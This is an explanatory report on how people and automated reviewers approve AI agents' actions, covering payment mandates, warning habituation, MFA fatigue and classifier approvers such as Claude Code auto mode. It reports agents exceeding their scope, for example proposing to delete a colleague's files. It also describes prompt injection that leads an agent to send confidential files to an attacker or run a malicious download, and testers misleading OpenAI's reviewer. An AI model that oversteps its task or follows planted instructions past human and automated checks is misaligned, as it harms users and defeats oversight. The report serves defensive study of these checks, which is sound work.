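European payment law lets one approval cover later payments in several cases. According to the European Commission, a customer can add a payee to a trusted list with a full approval, and the bank may then skip approval for payments to that payee. The rule sets no maximum amount. The exemption for a series of regular payments is narrower because the payee and amount must stay the same. Banks may also skip approval for online payments of up to 30 euros, provided that they limit either the total to 100 euros or the number of payments to five before asking again.

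AP2's version is the *open mandate*, in which a user approves limits in advance and lets the agent choose the purchase. The mandate names the agent's key, so a thief who copies the mandate cannot use it without that key. To stop an agent from making several purchases under one permission, AP2 forbids it to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. A compromised agent can ignore that rule, so other participants have to enforce it. Kodathala and colleagues found that a spending limit applies to total spending only if the company using AP2 keeps a running total. Otherwise, two purchases that each fit the budget both go through, even if together they exceed it.

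ASU's gateway writes the permission itself and includes its digest in what the phone signs. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses stay fixed. Only the amount, up to a maximum, and free text of limited length may vary. The permission applies to one tool in one session, and it has an expiry time and limits on the number of uses and the total amount.

Even this careful version had mixed results. In the test in which an agent tried to reach a new recipient, standing permissions cut attack success from 20% to zero for a simulated person who sometimes missed a changed address, because fewer prompts meant fewer chances to overlook one. But for a simulated person who approved 30% of prompts without reading them, standing permissions raised attack success from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

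The free text is another weak point. A permission to send Alice status reports fixes her address but not what the agent writes to her. If Alice is the attacker and the agent has read instructions she planted, it could send her confidential files even though the gateway enforces the permission correctly.

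## Whether people read the prompts they are shown

A customer can send 5,000 euros to a stranger even when the bank's prompt is genuine, its text matches the pending payment, and the approval works only once, for that payment. They may press Approve without reading the payee's name, read an account number without knowing whose it is, or refuse the request repeatedly and give in the tenth time it appears.

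These failures need different remedies. Clearer wording helps a customer who misunderstood the prompt, but not one who never looked at it. A limit on repeated requests mainly helps a customer whom an attacker is wearing down.

### Approving without reading

People pay less attention to things they see repeatedly, an effect psychologists call *habituation*. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual-processing centres dropped sharply when people saw a security warning for only the second time.

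Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured how habituation changes behaviour over three weeks. They asked students to install and rank three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as charging their credit card or deleting their photos, and students had to pass a quiz on these before starting. The analysis covered 102 students, who saw 7,248 permission warnings, about a third of which included a forbidden permission.

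At first, the students rejected 87% of the apps they were supposed to reject. By the end, those whose warning always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warning kept changing its appearance rejected 76%.

The students knew the rule and still rated the forbidden permissions as very worrying afterwards, so ignorance does not explain the decline. It may reflect a sensible conclusion rather than inattention, because nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning. But both groups had that experience, so the 21-point gap between them probably comes from the warning's appearance. Rejections also recovered somewhat after a day or more without warnings.

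These students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday, while a coding agent can ask for approval that many times within minutes. *The Fog of Warnings* describes experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different from the notifications or required a different way of responding. An agent's harmless requests could therefore make a user less attentive to the bank's prompts if the two look alike.

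Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. These high rates do not prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

An experiment in the later post provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

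Anthropic published this result to justify a product change, and the testers had no files of their own at risk. The drop over time also comes from comparing different people, so those who click quickly may be overrepresented among the testers who reached 50 prompts. Developers protecting their own work might do much better, but even if they caught such commands at three times the testers' rate, they would miss more than half.

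Developers describe themselves as more careful than that. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests, allowing several answers. They found that 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

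Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it if heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The survey can't show what causes the gap, but it gives little reason to expect that warning people about risks will be enough to make them review requests closely.

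### Reading without understanding

A developer who reads every prompt still has to judge what each command will do. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from an online game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Across more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three, and some kinds of threat were much harder to spot than others.

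| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Openly destructive | Delete everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Add a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Install a package with a look-alike name | 33.4% |
| Going beyond the task | Display the file that holds cloud login keys | 35.0% |

Players most often missed "npm run analyze", which 64.7% approved. The command runs the script listed as "analyze" in the project's settings file. The game displayed that script, which sent data to an outside server, in a log just above the prompt. Some players probably didn't read the log, and others may have read it without connecting it to the command. Putting the script's effects in the prompt would help both groups.

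Players also blocked safe commands. They refused 45% of requests to delete a folder of generated files, a routine step before rebuilding a program. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. Much of the difficulty was therefore in telling safe commands from threats, which extra caution does not solve.

The one-in-three figure is a poor estimate of what happens at work. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, so players had good reason to be suspicious, whereas a working developer may see none for weeks. The time limit had the opposite effect because it encouraged hasty answers. Players also chose to take part, many of them probably after seeing the game on the programmers' forum Hacker News, and one person could play many times. The comparison between types of command is more reliable because players saw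 every type under the same conditions.

Real incidents show the same difficulty. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let actions run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the user's files.

### Requests that keep coming back

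An attacker with a stolen password can make a login app send the account owner repeated approval prompts, a technique known as *push bombing* or *multi-factor authentication (MFA) fatigue*. Every prompt is genuine and accurate, but the attacker can log in if the owner mistakenly approves just one.

In September 2022, Uber described a breach in which the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password after malware stole it from the contractor's own device. The attacker tried to log in repeatedly, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The attacker could not get in until the contractor accepted one. The attacker then got into other employees' accounts and, through them, internal tools including Slack.

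The attacker's chances grow with every prompt, as they do with repeated guesses at a matched number. If someone has a 97% chance of refusing each request, independently of the others, the chance that they accept at least one is 9% after three requests, 46% after 20 and 95% after 100. Real answers are not independent, because some people become suspicious after the first few requests and others become tired.

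The standard defences limit the number of requests:

- A **rate limit** caps the number of requests in a given period.
- **One pending request at a time** prevents a pile of prompts from building up, so a person can deal with each one separately.
- **Lockout after refusals** treats repeated refusals as a sign of an attack and stops further requests.

The limits have to apply to each person rather than each session, or the attacker can avoid them by opening new sessions. An attacker can also trigger a lockout on purpose to keep the owner out of their account. A service can reduce this risk by blocking only the device or network that sends the requests and telling the owner to change the password.

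Number matching makes a mistake on each prompt less likely, which limits do not do. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulation, a persistent agent succeeded about half the time despite such limits.

### Asking less often

Fewer prompts should leave people with more attention for each one. Sandboxes safely reduce the number of prompts if they are set up well, and users also find their own ways to reduce it. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience.

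These shortcuts can allow far more than users intend. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had permanently allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any program. One user had allowed the command that starts another copy of Codex with its restrictions off.

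Fewer prompts also don't guarantee more careful answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, all described in plain language. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

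| How decisions were made | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| AI model allows some actions and passes on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model forwarded all seven unrequested actions for approval, yet people approved nearly half of them. Participants who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. They may have felt that setting rules had already protected them, but the study did not test this.

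The experiment lasted about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up, which may have hidden the benefit of fewer prompts. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setting group later than the others. Participants may also have welcomed some actions they hadn't requested. Of the 34 people who decided on everything, 30 allowed an extra call to the airport to confirm a flight.

Whether people read a prompt may depend as much on what it asks about as on how often it appears. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, but they clearly read many of them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of changed code were also less likely to approve several kinds of risky action. Yet *Reframing LLM Agent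 Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in released products show only a raw command on a single line.

The agent may depart from an approved plan, so the controlling system would still have to check each action against it.

### Letting software approve

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced an AI reviewer that can answer most approval requests in place of the user. OpenAI released its version for Codex in April. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the agent's sandbox stays the same, but a separate agent decides whether an action may go outside it. In an illustration from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven, only three of which led to a question for the user.

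Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that a later release extended this default to every plan, and that a project's settings files cannot switch the mode on. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that users who had already chosen another default keep it unless they agree to change.

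Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This limits how long a misdirected agent can keep trying, but the hardest cases then go to a person who may have stopped expecting prompts.

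Automated approvers don't get tired, but they still make mistakes. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files, and recorded which actions their approvers allowed beyond the permitted scope. The table lists those results alongside results from the companies' own tests.

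| Test | Approver | Bad actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| The dangerous commands shown to Anthropic's testers | Claude Code | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what Anthropic's staff had authorised | Claude Code, earlier version | 17% |
| Artificial cases of an overeager agent, by OpenAI | Codex | 9.7% |
| Out-of-scope actions when the request did not state the limits, by Yang and colleagues | Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code | 54%, 93%, 80% |
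| The same actions when the request stated the limits | Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code | 8%, 20–26%, 20% |

The high rates in the fourth row come mostly from missing information. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a project but did not say that it should delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the approver agreed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. More capable models did not reliably do better.

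A person answering the prompt might have known whose files they were. An automated approver needs someone to write that knowledge down in advance. When the agents repeated the tasks with such limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. But the researchers took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, and ordinary users would probably leave some out.

The case for automation is strong for clearly dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked six that auto mode would have allowed. Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode's would have raised the share of commands caught by less than one percentage point.

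The evidence on prompt injection is less clear. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 attack scenarios, each repeated ten times, and no attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the company's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection the approver adds. In Codex, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when the model had full access and 5.8% with automatic review.

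In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that an automated approver is better than constant prompts but wants more independent testing. Willison's example is a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to download some "model files" before running the tests. The download tool is malicious, but the command looks like ordinary preparation. An attacker who finds a command that gets past one copy of an approver can try it on every other user of the same product, whereas people are likely to make more varied mistakes.

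The companies acknowledge that their reviewers can make mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against treating the reviewer as a security guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Willison puts more trust in a sandbox with fixed rules, because its limits hold even if a person or an AI misjudges a command. Operating-system makers can set such limits too. Pandey (2026) reports in *Apple wants to stop you from blindly trusting AI agents* that Apple plans stricter controls on Full Disk Access, a permission that gives a program access to most of a Mac user's files.
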